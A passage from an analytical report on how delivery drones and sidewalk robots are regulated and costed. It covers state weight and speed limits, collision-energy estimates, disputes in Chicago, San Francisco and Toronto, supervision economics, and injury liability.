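| Richardson, February 2026 | Amazon; the NTSB did not open one at first | Not reported |
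| Huntington Woods, November 2026 | FAA; the NTSB was gathering information | Not reported |

Amazon itself decided on both documented pauses. The FAA had a clear veto in early 2025, when Amazon needed its approval for the altitude changes. In Tolleson, Amazon announced that flights would resume on the day the agencies said they would investigate, so it relied on its own review without waiting for theirs.

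This approach suits faults that engineers can find and remove. None of the later collisions on DroneXL's list involved a drone switching off its motors in mid-air, which suggests that the altitude fix worked. The approach did less well with cables. A year after Waco, an MK30 hit another cable at the same stage of a delivery, and the public can't tell whether Amazon changed anything in between.

A numerical limit would flag a service that keeps crashing for different reasons, even if each looks fixable. Suppose the FAA allowed one crash per 100,000 flight hours and reviewed the exemption once there was less than a 5% chance of at least that many crashes at that rate. If the fleet flew 33,000 hours between January and mid-August, two crashes would trigger a review. If it flew 167,000, it would take five. To set the trigger, the FAA would need to know the hours flown. It would also have to decide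 whether two drones hitting the same crane count as one crash or two. I would count two crashes with one cause, since Amazon had nine minutes after the first to prevent the second.

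## Sidewalk robots: states that set weight and speed limits, cities that refuse

US states admitted sidewalk robots with far less scrutiny than the FAA gave delivery drones. From 2017 on, legislatures capped the robots' weight and speed and required them to yield to pedestrians. They also required brakes, lights and a human who could take over, and often liability insurance. They did not set a maximum failure rate. Resistance came mostly from cities, where residents encountered the robots on sidewalks. San Francisco, Toronto and part of Chicago restricted them, and in each case politicians had very little data on harm.

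### From 50 pounds to 550

Virginia passed the first of these laws in 2017, according to Smart Cities Dive. The bill, *VA HB2016* (LegiScan, 2017), covered electric devices that weigh less than 50 pounds without cargo and go no faster than 10 miles per hour. The Code of Virginia (2017) also required a human operator to be "actively controlling or monitoring" the robot. It banned hazardous cargo, including ammunition, and allowed robots on public roads only to cross them.

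States soon loosened their limits. Virginia raised its weight limit to 500 pounds in 2020, according to Plural's *Electric personal delivery devices; changes related to devices* (2020). Pennsylvania went further the same year with Act 106. The state's permit page, *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, lists a maximum of 550 pounds without cargo, 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas and 25 on a road or its shoulder. The law classes the robots as pedestrians, but they must yield to human pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas. Pittsburgh City Paper called it arguably one of the least restrictive state laws outside Florida and compared it with Washington state's 120-pound limit.

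These rules specify the machine's features but set few standards for how well it must work. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Equipment* (2020) requires brakes that bring the robot to a complete stop from 25 miles per hour or less but gives no stopping distance, so a robot that stops in 30 feet and one that needs 150 would both comply.

Rules on human operators have also varied. A bill that the Kentucky legislature (2026) received in February would allow 500-pound robots at up to 10 miles per hour in pedestrian areas if a human is "capable of monitoring and exercising control". Virginia's 2017 law required a human to be monitoring and controlling the robot, whereas the Kentucky bill would let a robot drive with nobody watching as long as someone could step in.

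### How hard can a legal robot hit?

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 35 kg robot at 6 km/h, about the pace of a brisk walk, has 49 joules. A 250 kg robot at 19 km/h, roughly Pennsylvania's limits for pedestrian areas, has about 3,500, or 70 times as much.

Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, reports crash tests in which 60 kg robots moving at 11 km/h could cause severe injuries, especially to children, whose heads and torsos are at the height of the impact. A robot of that weight and speed has about 280 joules of kinetic energy. Pennsylvania's limits allow more than 12 times that. According to the magazine, current robots such as Starship's generally weigh at most 45 kg and go no faster than 7 km/h, which works out to about 85 joules at those maximums.

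Comparing kinetic energies exaggerates the effect of weight, however, because a heavy robot that knocks someone over keeps moving and keeps most of its energy. If a robot of mass M hits a standing person of mass m at speed v, and the two then move off together, the energy that the collision itself absorbs is

½ × (M × m) / (M + m) × v²

The table applies this to a 20 kg child. The model ignores where the robot hits and how soft its front is, but it shows what each limit controls.

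| Robot | Mass and speed | Kinetic energy | Energy absorbed in hitting the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small robot at walking pace | 35 kg, 6 km/h | 49 J | 18 J |
| Virginia's 2017 limits | 23 kg, 16 km/h | 230 J | 110 J |
| Robot in the crash tests | 60 kg, 11 km/h | 280 J | 70 J |
| Virginia's 2020 weight limit, at 10 mph | 227 kg, 16 km/h | 2,300 J | 180 J |
| Pennsylvania's limits | 250 kg, 19 km/h | 3,500 J | 260 J |

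Virginia's original law, the strictest in the table, still let robots travel faster than the crash-test robot and so hit a child harder. Raising the weight limit tenfold multiplied the kinetic energy by ten but the energy absorbed in a collision by less than two. For a child who can be pushed aside, a lower speed limit would therefore help much more than a lower weight limit. Weight matters more if the robot pins someone against a wall or runs over them.

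In Chicago, the companies keep their robots well below these limits. Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, the two operators there, told CBS News that their robots can't go faster than 5 miles per hour (*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*). At that speed, a robot has a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 10 miles per hour.

An energy cap does not protect a pedestrian who trips over a robot. A 75 kg adult falling from standing height releases about 660 joules, even if the robot is parked. That is more than 13 times the energy of the small robot in the table.

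### When a state overrules its cities

Several state laws limit what cities can do about the robots. In Virginia, robots may use any pavement or crossing in any county, city or town. Under the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* (2021), a locality can't ban them from the side of a slow road where no pavement is available, although it may add requirements. As of July 2026, the code still authorises them statewide.

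Pennsylvania gives its cities a little more power. Under *Local regulation* (2020) in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, a municipality may ban robots from a road or pedestrian area if, after consulting the operator, it determines that they would be a hazard there.

This is the reverse of the burden of proof in aviation. A drone company has to convince the FAA or a European authority that its aircraft is reliable enough, while a Pennsylvania town has to find that a robot is dangerous. The town would struggle to show this with statistics, because the operator holds the mileage data and camera footage, but it could still point to visible problems such as a narrow pavement.

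Philadelphia may be able to keep delivery robots out without any finding that they are hazardous. Councilmember Jeffery Young has proposed a $1,000 surcharge on each delivery a robot makes over the city's sidewalks. A June opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argued that the surcharge would push the robots out entirely, which seems right for a service that mostly carries restaurant meals. It is unclear whether the surcharge would survive a challenge under state law.

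Other cities manage robots through permits. In Los Angeles, operators must meet insurance, indemnity and fee requirements (American Legal Publishing, 2023). LADOT, the city's transport department, requires companies to renew their permits every year and can adjust the terms each time. Washington, D.C. wrote its permit terms after a pilot that ended in 2018, and DDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices* sets the speed limit at 10 miles per hour. If someone is collecting new evidence, yearly renewal lets a city respond to it.

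### San Francisco and Toronto

San Francisco restricted sidewalk robots in 2017, when only a few had appeared on its streets. Norman Yee, a member of the Board of Supervisors (the city's council), first proposed a complete ban. In December the board instead approved a permit system that capped robots at three per company and nine citywide. Companies could use them only for testing, in industrial areas with few pedestrians, at no more than 3 miles per hour and with a human operator within 30 feet.

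So few robots had run there that the supervisors had no useful record of injuries, and they mostly had arguments about what pavements are for. Planetizen's *What Would Delivery Robots Mean for Public Space?* quotes the director of the pedestrian group Walk San Francisco, who thought people live in cities because they can walk to a pharmacy, and don't want a toothbrush delivered to their door. Renia Ehrenfeucht, a planning professor at the University of New Mexico, warned in the same article that hundreds of robots would make pavements work more like bike lanes, with no room for games or sitting down.

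The cap also made it nearly impossible to gather better evidence in the city. Nine robots that each drove 10 hours a day at 3 miles per hour would cover about 99,000 miles a year. Showing that they cause fewer than one serious injury per million miles would require 3 million miles without a serious injury, which would take 30 years. The result would apply to empty industrial streets with an employee close by, and companies don't want to use the robots that way.

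San Francisco's cap of nine robots could still be justified, because Ehrenfeucht was concerned about hundreds of robots that work perfectly, and a longer safety record would not answer that concern. But a city needs more than nine robots to learn from a pilot. San Francisco issued its first permit in 2019 to the delivery company Postmates, whose robot unit later became Serve Robotics. CBS News was still citing the city's restrictions in late 2025.

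Toronto's council went further in December 2021 and banned the robots from pavements and bike lanes. Its accessibility advisory committee had warned that they would endanger older people, children and people with limited mobility or sight. One small company, Tiny Mile, was running remotely controlled robots in the city at the time. The council meant the ban to last until the province of Ontario set up a pilot programme.

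Like San Francisco, Toronto acted on disability advocates' forecast of harm, without a measured rate. The forecast was reasonable, since a robot that stops in the middle of a narrow pavement can block a wheelchair. But the council could not have known how often that would happen, and the ban prevented anyone from finding out in Toronto. CBS News cited the ban as a precedent in its coverage of Chicago.

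### Chicago's pilot

Chicago's city council approved a pilot programme for sidewalk robots in 2022, under then-mayor Lori Lightfoot. City officials expected to assess it midway and perhaps change the rules for the rest, according to Smart Cities Dive. The same article reported that researchers who had studied pilots elsewhere thought the robots were not ready for permanent programmes.

Coco began operating in Chicago in late 2024, and a council committee considered renewing its permit in May 2025, McDevitt reported in The Daily Line. Serve launched in 14 neighbourhoods that September, its first expansion into the Midwest (Serve Robotics, 2025). By February 2026 each company had about 50 robots in the city, according to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026).

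Opposition grew with the fleet. Josh Robertson, who lives in Lincoln Park, started a petition after his family instinctively moved aside for a robot coming towards them with its headlights on. He asked the city to pause the pilot until it had published its safety and accessibility findings, held a hearing and set clear rules. More than 2,350 people had signed by 8 December, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and about 3,700 by the following March. Robertson also added an incident form, which had collected about 850 reports by February.

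That month Alderman Daniel La Spata of the 1st Ward refused to let either company expand there, though he let Coco keep a small area where it already operated. La Spata (2026), in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, told residents that 83.7% of survey respondents strongly disagreed with an expansion. Hundreds of people responded in a ward of roughly 55,000, and people with strong opinions are more likely to respond, so the true share was probably lower. But a margin that wide is still good evidence that many residents didn't want more robots.

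On 22 March a Serve robot drove through a glass panel of a bus shelter in West Town, and on 24 March a Coco robot did the same in Old Town. Nobody was hurt. The companies described the causes in *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), a news article that the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics lab, reposted.

Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said the robot had three kinds of sensor so that if one missed something, the others would catch it, but all three missed the glass. Vijay Kumar, Pennsylvania's dean of engineering, suspected that changing light and reflections were the cause. He noted that dirt and snow make shelters easier to detect in winter, and that rain then washes the glass clear. If he is right, the three sensors did not fail independently on glass, much like flight computers that share a software bug.

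In Coco's crash, the robot's sensors had trouble with the bus shelter's glass in dull light, and a remote operator then decided to go through the shelter to get around a post. The state laws treat a human who can take over as a safeguard, but here the human helped cause the crash. Serve changed its software to slow its robots near bus shelters, and Coco gave its operators more training.

Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a reprint of a Chicago Tribune article, includes Coco's reply that this was its first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries. Miles are the wrong unit here because a robot can hit a glass shelter only if it passes one, and most of Coco's million miles were probably in places with few shelters or drier weather. Coco could instead have counted how many shelters its robots had passed in similar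 light.

La Spata thought the crashes strengthened the case that the robots could hardly operate safely in Chicago. Mayor Brandon Johnson replied that the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing the city what worked and what needed to improve. Both were reacting to two crashes, which are too few to estimate a crash rate.

The city has since let the service grow. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several Coco robots rerouted at the same time at the end of August and crowded together on a pavement, which the company blamed on a "deployment error". CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reports that Serve expanded in December into three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents. The 1st Ward's refusal kept the robots out of that ward only. Unless the council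 acts, the pilot ends in May 2027.

### The harms people have reported

The injuries on record are mostly minor. Anthony Jonas needed stitches after he turned a corner near his Chicago apartment, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag. A restaurant worker told ABC7 Chicago that a robot had rammed into the back of her leg (*Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*).

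OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, mentions a more serious case, a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone. The entry wrongly describes the delivery machines as humanoid robots and later includes a statement that the underlying article describes no realised harm. The cyclist's injuries may be real, but the entry is too unreliable to support a statistic.

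The most common complaint in reports to Robertson's petition was that robots stopped in the middle of a pavement or crossing, according to CBS News. Some of these reports came from people who use wheelchairs, walkers or crutches. In September 2025 a Serve robot in West Hollywood, a city in the Los Angeles area, cut in front of a man on a mobility scooter and stopped, and the two collided. A video of the collision spread widely, and press reports mentioned no serious injury.

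Interference with emergency services is the least documented risk. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere* mentions a Serve robot that drove through a police cordon in Los Angeles in 2022. A robot that ignores a cordon could also get in the way of paramedics or firefighters, but one case with no reported delay isn't enough to estimate how likely that is.

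People also damage the robots. Chicago's records for 2025 include a Coco robot recovered from a canal and three Serve robots found flipped over.

### Can anyone calculate a rate?

No US agency appears to collect nationwide data on sidewalk robots' incidents and mileage. The Food Institute, a trade publisher, found accident statistics hard to find. The AI Incident Database's *Sidewalk users* page lists both Chicago shelter crashes, but the database relies on submissions and doesn't record the robots' mileage.

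Chicago's permits require sidewalk robot companies to report injuries, and city staff review monthly reports, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). In December 2025 the city also added a category for the robots to 311, its phone and online service for complaints. The Tribune reported that in 2025 Coco and Serve together logged nearly 30,000 miles and reported "just a handful" of safety incidents.

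If a handful means five, the rate was one incident per 6,000 miles. With only five incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 2,600 miles to one per 18,500.

Residents had submitted more than 350 entries to Robertson's form by early December 2025, which would be about one per 86 miles, or 70 times the companies' rate. Nobody has verified the entries, several may describe the same event, and a campaign to pause the robots will attract people who dislike them. The entries also include blockages, which a company might not count as safety incidents. Even if only one entry in ten were valid, the rate would be seven times what the companies reported.

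The companies' reports could also miss injuries if the operator decides what counts as one. The Tribune described a 33-year-old man, apparently Jonas, who needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot. Serve's representative told the paper that he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although the company later processed a claim for him.

Complaint numbers are just as hard to compare between cities. Coco runs 50 to 100 robots in Santa Monica, California, and the official in charge of the programme told Next City that complaints are infrequent (*Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, 2026). Chicago has a similar number of robots but hundreds of complaints. Chicago's snow, narrow pavements and well-publicised complaint form may each explain part of the difference.

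### What disability groups and pedestrians object to

Injury rates leave out most of what these groups object to. A person who can step off the kerb can walk around a stopped robot, but someone in a wheelchair may have to wait for it to move or turn back to the last ramp. These delays aren't injuries, so a company could report no injuries even if its robots delayed the same few people every day.

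A robot that stops on a sidewalk can easily block a wheelchair user. The usual US accessibility standard requires a clear path at least 36 inches wide. Pennsylvania allows robots up to 32 inches wide, and on a five-foot sidewalk a robot that wide would leave only 28 inches, even if it stopped at the edge. A 22-inch robot would leave 38 inches if it kept to one side, but 19 inches on each side if it stopped in the middle, which is too little for a wheelchair to pass.

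Blind pedestrians face a different problem, since they may not know that a robot is there. *Robots Among Us*, a study of people and delivery robots in San José, California, found that sighted people can also be unsure where a robot will go next, because the eye contact and body language that pedestrians use with each other don't work with it. Robertson's family moved aside because they didn't know what else to do.

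The other objection is that pedestrians haven't consented. WBEZ notes that restaurant customers can opt out of robot delivery in the app, but people on the pavement have no such choice. Like a family under a drone corridor, they bear the inconvenience while the customer and the company get most of the benefit. After the bus shelter crashes, La Spata asked what residents gained. Those who never order delivery may gain very little, apart from any reduction in traffic.

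### What the operators answer

The companies reply that their robots are slow and light, and that few people have been hurt. The energy figures support them on collisions, at least at current speeds. A 45 kg robot moving at 5 miles per hour has about 110 joules of kinetic energy, and it usually brakes before it reaches anyone.

They also argue that robots replace cars. Serve told Axios that two-ton cars handle about 90% of last-mile deliveries, and Kashani claims that every robot trip means one fewer car trip. A car is far more dangerous than a sidewalk robot, but robots reduce injuries overall only if they hurt fewer people than the cars they replace would have hurt making the same deliveries.

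According to figures that Zipline published, cars in the United States injure about one person per 1.2 million miles. If every one of the 30,000 miles that robots traveled in Chicago in 2025 had replaced a mile of driving, the robots would have prevented about 0.025 injuries. But they injured at least one person, Jonas. Even if city driving were ten times as dangerous as average, they would have prevented only about a quarter of an injury.

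One cut eyelid is much less serious than many car injuries, and car crashes also kill people. Drivers' minor injuries may go unreported, and a car may cover more miles per delivery than a robot does. The sum mainly shows that the low number of robot injuries so far can't support the car argument, because the robots have driven too little to prevent many car injuries. Robots also replace some trips that were never made by car. Chicago's bicycle couriers, such as Cut Cats, compete for the same short deliveries, and a dispatcher there told WBEZ that robots could threaten the business.

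The operators' better argument may be that their robots can help improve pavements for the people who complain about the robots. Coco sends obstacle data from its robots to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*). In January 2026 West Hollywood began using data and fees from delivery robots to find and pay for pavement repairs. Camron Bridgford, who worked on a four-city pilot in 2021, told Next City that missing pavements, poor ramps and bad maintenance were the biggest barriers. A wheelchair user might well accept an occasional robot in exchange for a kerb ramp, but the trade is fair only if the ramps get built and the people who bear the inconvenience have a say in it.

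### What would settle it

The most common complaint, that robots block people's way, is also the easiest to measure because blockages happen often. Serious injuries are so rare that a city would need millions of miles of robot travel to establish a rate. If a robot blocked someone's way once every 1,000 miles, the 30,000 miles robots traveled in Chicago in 2025 would have produced about 30 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third either way.

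The robots could collect most of the data themselves. Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, so the company could log every stop longer than, say, 10 seconds, along with the width it left clear. An outside auditor would need to check a sample, since the company has an interest in the result. In October 2026 two class-action lawsuits accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric data, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy* (2026), but a log of stop times and widths wouldn't need to include anyone's face.

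A city could check the companies' injury reports against 311 complaints and insurance claims. Jonas's case would then appear even if Serve left it out. Several cities would have to pool their figures, using one definition, to get enough miles. According to Next City, officials from different cities have been meeting to discuss data-sharing rules, and they say robot companies have been more willing to share data than robotaxi companies.

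Uber Eats and DoorDash could test the claim about cars by randomly assigning eligible short orders to a robot or an ordinary courier and recording how the courier travelled. After a few thousand orders, they would know roughly how many car miles each robot delivery saves. Serve's figure of 90% might hold in car-dependent suburbs but be much too high in the Loop, Chicago's central business district.

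Measuring blockages would not settle all of the dispute. A low rate might persuade La Spata's constituents, but they might still prefer to keep the pavement for people, and a council is entitled to weigh that preference without waiting for the data. In the meantime, a city could set a sensible minimum by confining robots to pavements wide enough to leave 36 inches clear when one stops, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. Chicago's council has until May 2027 to choose its own rules, and the city already has the monthly reports the council would need.

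## Scout, Roxo and DroneUp: programmes ended by their owners

In the first week of October 2022, Amazon ended field tests of its sidewalk robot, Scout, and FedEx cancelled its own robot, Roxo. In August 2024 the drone company DroneUp closed 18 of its 33 delivery sites at Walmart stores. Amazon and FedEx said their robots fell short on customers' needs or business value, and DroneUp said its markets were too small. None of the three blamed a safety rule, but the cost of a delivery depends heavily on how often the machine needs a person's help, so a cost problem can also be a reliability problem.

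### Two sidewalk robots cancelled in one week

Amazon started with six Scout delivery robots in Snohomish County, Washington, in early 2019. It later added Irvine in California, Franklin in Tennessee, and Atlanta, according to Supermarket News' *Amazon shelves pilot of robotic delivery vehicle* (2022). Scout was the size of a small cooler and moved at walking pace. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that it stopped at the customer's front door and opened its lid, and that a human minder accompanied it during tests.

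Amazon said it had learned of "aspects of the program that weren't meeting customers' needs", but did not name them. One may have been that somebody had to be at home to unload the robot, whereas a driver can leave a parcel on the step. The company kept a small team and told Reuters (2022) that it was not abandoning the project altogether.

About 400 people worked on Scout, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Scraps Scout Home Delivery Robot Tests*. If each cost Amazon $150,000 a year, which is a guess, the team cost $60 million a year. Starship says its robots deliver for $3 to $4 less than a human rider. At a saving of $3 each, Amazon would have needed 20 million Scout deliveries a year just to pay the team, twice as many as Starship had made in total by April 2026.

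FedEx built Roxo with DEKA, the company behind the iBot, a wheelchair that climbs steps. According to autoevolution's *It's Not a Good Year for Delivery Robots*, Roxo could climb kerbs and steps, carry up to 100 pounds and reach 10 miles per hour while human operators watched it. FedEx's *Delivering the Future* (2019) presented the robot as an answer to the complexity and expense of same-day delivery, and named Walmart, Target and Pizza Hut among the retailers helping FedEx assess the need. FedEx tested Roxo in the United States and abroad, most recently in Dubai.

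Sriram Krishnasam, FedEx's chief transformation officer, announced the end of Roxo in an internal memo, writing that it "did not meet necessary near-term value requirements" (Contreras, 2022, *FedEx Shuts Down Roxo Same Day Delivery Service*). Neither FedEx nor Amazon seems to have published a cost per delivery.

Companies choose their words carefully when they cancel something, so these statements are weak evidence on their own, but the timing supports them. Virginia and Pennsylvania loosened their limits on robots in 2020, while both programmes were running. Starship, which had no parent company, cut 11% of its staff in June 2022. Amazon also kept its delivery drone, even though it faced a much stricter regulator and had set a field on fire the year before. If safety rules had decided which programme to drop, Amazon would more likely have dropped the drone.

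### DroneUp's $30 delivery

Unlike Amazon and FedEx, DroneUp disclosed its cost per delivery. Its chief executive, Tom Walker, told Axios that a drone delivery cost the company about $30 and that it was aiming for less than $7, close to the cost of delivery by road. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that DroneUp ended the service in Phoenix, Salt Lake City and Tampa, where it had begun in 2022, and that 70 people lost their jobs as a result. Walker said those markets were too small to be sustainable.

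In Utah, customers paid $3.99 and had to live within a mile of a store, according to Axios' *Walmart halts delivery drones in Utah* (2024). The fee fell about $26 short of the cost of each delivery.

The job losses allow a rough estimate of how few deliveries each site made. Seventy people at 18 sites is about four per site. If all of them worked there full time at $30 an hour, staff cost about $4,700 per site per week. At a cost of $30 per delivery, each site would have made about 22 deliveries a day. To get the cost per delivery below $7 with the same staff, a site would need about 95 a day. Rent, drones and other fixed costs would raise both delivery counts.

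If people order at the same rate everywhere, a site that wants to go from 22 deliveries to 95 by reaching more homes must extend its delivery radius from one mile to about 2.1. Flights of that length go beyond the operator's sight and need the FAA's permission. FLYING reported that recent permissions for such flights around Dallas supported DroneUp's decision to concentrate there. Walker blamed the size of the markets, but a one-mile radius also limits how many homes a site can reach in any market.

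A safety rule about where drones may fly probably contributed to DroneUp's losses, and DroneUp could not have satisfied it just by crashing less often. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because Walmart was already working with Wing and Zipline in Dallas under the same regulator. FLYING reported that Walmart later ended its contract with DroneUp, sold its stake in the company and continued with the other two.

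### What each delivery has to pay for

The price of a delivery has to cover the machine, the site where someone loads and charges it, and the people who supervise it. The machine can be the cheapest of these. *Analytical model for large-scale design of sidewalk delivery robot systems* (2023) assumes a $5,000 robot that lasts two years, or $6.85 a day, plus $0.06 a mile for maintenance. A robot making 20 deliveries a day, each a two-mile round trip, would cost about 46 cents per delivery.

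Supervision can cost much more:

supervision cost per delivery = hourly wage ÷ (machines per supervisor × deliveries per machine-hour)

At a wage of $30 an hour and two deliveries per machine-hour, supervision costs $15 per delivery with one supervisor per machine and $0.75 with one supervisor for 20 machines. The table also shows the costs when each machine makes only one delivery every two hours.

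| Machines per supervisor | Two deliveries per machine-hour | One delivery every two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| 5 | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| 20 | $0.75 | $3.00 |
| 40 | $0.38 | $1.50 |

Most of the saving comes from going from one machine to five, which saves $12 per delivery in the middle column. Going from 20 to 40 saves less than 40 cents, so beyond about 20, a company gains more by keeping its machines busy.

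McKinsey's *Drones take to the sky, potentially disrupting last-mile delivery* gives similar figures using a more detailed model. It estimates that a drone delivery costs about $13.50 when each operator handles one drone, with labour making up as much as 95% of the cost. At 20 drones per operator, the estimate falls to between $1.50 and $2. Dividing only the labour cost by 20 would bring the total to about $1.30, so the model seems to include some extra cost for the technology that replaces operators. PwC's *Global Drone Deliveries Report* estimated an average cost of $6 to $25, so DroneUp's $30 looks high but not absurd.

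Speed limits also affect the supervision cost per delivery. Suppose a robot makes a two-mile round trip and spends ten minutes on loading and handover. At 5 miles per hour it makes about 1.8 deliveries an hour, and at 10 miles per hour about 2.7. With one supervisor per robot, the lower limit raises the supervision cost from $11 to $17 per delivery. With 20 robots per supervisor, the cost rises only from 55 cents to 85, so a low speed limit costs an operator very little if its robots are reliable enough to share a supervisor.

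### How reliability sets the supervision ratio

A supervisor can look after many machines only if each one seldom needs help. Suppose each request takes three minutes, and the supervisor should be busy at most half the time so that help usually comes quickly. A robot that needs help once an hour takes up 5% of the supervisor's time, so one person can handle ten robots.

| One three-minute request every | Robots per supervisor | Supervision cost per delivery |
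|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1 | $15.00 |
| 1 hour | 10 | $1.50 |
| 2 hours | 20 | $0.75 |
| 10 hours | 100 | $0.15 |

Halving how often a robot needs human help halves the cost of supervising it. A robot can therefore be too expensive because it is not reliable enough, and its owner could cancel it over cost without reviewing its safety.

Regulators can also set the ratio directly. If a law requires one person to watch each robot, supervision costs $15 per delivery however rarely the robot needs help. If an official read Virginia's 2017 law that way, a delivery could cost over $14 more there than under Kentucky's looser 2026 bill. The FAA required the Wingcopter to pass its tests at the full ratio of 20 drones per pilot, which lets a company lower its supervision costs by proving that its drones can operate at that ratio.

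Requests for help are a different kind of failure from injuries, though. A robot that stops whenever it is unsure may be very safe and still need constant attention. A company can also save money by assigning more robots to each supervisor, which makes the robots wait longer for help. If each robot in the table needs help every two hours, and requests come at random and vary in length, the average wait is about two minutes when one supervisor covers 20 robots and about six minutes with 32. Moving from 20 to 32 saves the company 28 cents per delivery, but anyone in a wheelchair stuck behind a stopped robot also waits longer.

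Some problems need a person on the spot. If an employee earning $30 an hour spends half an hour rescuing a robot on one delivery in five, rescues add $3 to the average delivery, compared with 15 cents if they are needed on one in 100. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) simulated a commercially available delivery robot on crowded pavements with seven kinds of navigation software, and every one lost money. The best performer delivered on time and intact in 70 of 100 runs, but in 20 others a person would have had to recover the robot. It lost $28.40 per run, and the expected cost of injuring pedestrians made up $14.38 of its expenses. The simulation used research software and injury data adapted from car crashes, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to Starship's or Serve's finances. Even so, poor reliability can quickly use up a delivery fee of a few dollars.

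At the other extreme, supervision would cost almost nothing per vehicle. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that about 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every car drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. Waymo's test cars handed back control at that rate in California in 2018. About 12 million vehicles are on American roads at any moment, so each operator would cover roughly 600 moving cars.

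Such ratios depend on the machines not all needing help at once. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models driverless taxis whose requests can arrive together. With batches of 500, a fleet of 1,000 needs no more operators than it has vehicles, a much weaker result than Goodall's. In August 2026, a single error stopped several Coco robots together, crowding one Chicago pavement. A company that staffs for the average day will have too few people when a software fault or network failure stops its whole fleet.

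### The companies that kept going

Serve Robotics is the best-documented of the companies that kept growing, because it is publicly listed and files accounts. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, describes labour as the largest cost of delivery. Serve's robots drive themselves in some areas, so one remote supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. The company contrasts this with competitors' remotely operated robots, but its description of the technology doesn't specify how many deliveries one supervisor can oversee.

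In the same report, Serve writes that complying with laws and regulations has had no material effect on its spending, results or competitive position, and that it expects none. This doesn't count the business it loses where a city or ward keeps its robots out. Investors worry instead that Serve spent $18.0 million in 2025 on the direct costs of earning $2.65 million in revenue.

Building more robots did not solve this. Serve had built over 2,000 by the end of 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 an average of only 792 made deliveries on a given day, including its hospital robots, according to Serve Robotics (2026). Those robots were available for a combined 9,809 hours a day. Over the quarter, the fleet earned about $2.60 per available hour, while the company's direct costs were about $13.50 per available hour, though some of those costs belong to its software business. At two deliveries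 an hour, $13.50 would come to less than $7 per delivery, the target DroneUp set itself, but the robots evidently made fewer deliveries than that.

Deliveries through Uber fell for the first time after 17 quarters of growth, and Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, blamed low use of the robots, according to a transcript of the company's earnings call (Serve Robotics, 2026). Serve cut its revenue forecast for the year from $26 million to between $9 million and $10 million. It also decided not to renew its agreement with Uber, which sold its stake in Serve (Axios, *Serve Robotics plots new strategy after breakup with Uber Eats*, 2026). By then, advertising on the robots made up nearly half of Serve's food delivery revenue. Third-quarter revenue fell to $2.83 million (Sanders, *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS*, 2026).

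Serve has responded by looking for cheaper sites and more orders. In Washington, D.C., it charges and maintains its robots in existing parking facilities instead of building new depots. It has also added Grubhub and more DoorDash cities. Walmart took a similar approach with drones in 2024, concentrating on the Dallas area, where it planned to reach 1.8 million residents. Wing and Zipline now deliver for it at a much larger scale. A drone that can fly 7.5 miles, as Amazon's can, reaches 56 times the area that DroneUp served from each store in Utah, so one site's staff and equipment can serve far more customers.

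Starship, Coco and Zipline don't publish accounts like Serve's, and Wing is one small part of Alphabet, so outsiders can't check whether their deliveries are profitable. Starship says it undercuts human riders, which suggests that its costs are much lower than Serve's, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. Growth alone doesn't show that deliveries are profitable, because investors can fund it. Investors gave Serve $261 million in 2025, more than three times the cash its operations used that year. Its operations used another $85 million in the first half of 2026, which left it with about $240 million. At that pace the money would last about 17 months.

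## Who pays when a delivery machine causes harm

The price of a delivery should also cover the harm that the machine does to people who didn't order anything. Whether the operator pays for that harm depends on what an injured person has to prove, how much insurance the operator carries and whether the person makes a claim. If operators reliably paid, they would have a financial reason to prevent crashes, and regulators would have less need to set a maximum failure rate.

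### What an injured person has to prove

Trudy Perez says a Starship robot knocked her down in September 2023, when she was 73 and working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University. She alleges in her lawsuit that the robot crossed in front of her and then reversed into her leg as she walked behind it, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). Her lawyers say she suffered a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment. The responding police officer recorded a cut on her arm, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

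Perez is suing for negligence, so she has to show that Starship or its staff failed to take reasonable care. Her complaint also names an unidentified remote operator, who she says either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. The Arizona Legislature's statute, *28-1223. Operator*, requires only that a human agent be "capable of monitoring or exercising physical control", so a supervisor who was looking at another robot may not have broken it. Fox 10 Phoenix describes the law more strictly, as requiring someone to monitor each robot actively. That reading would help Perez if nobody was watching.

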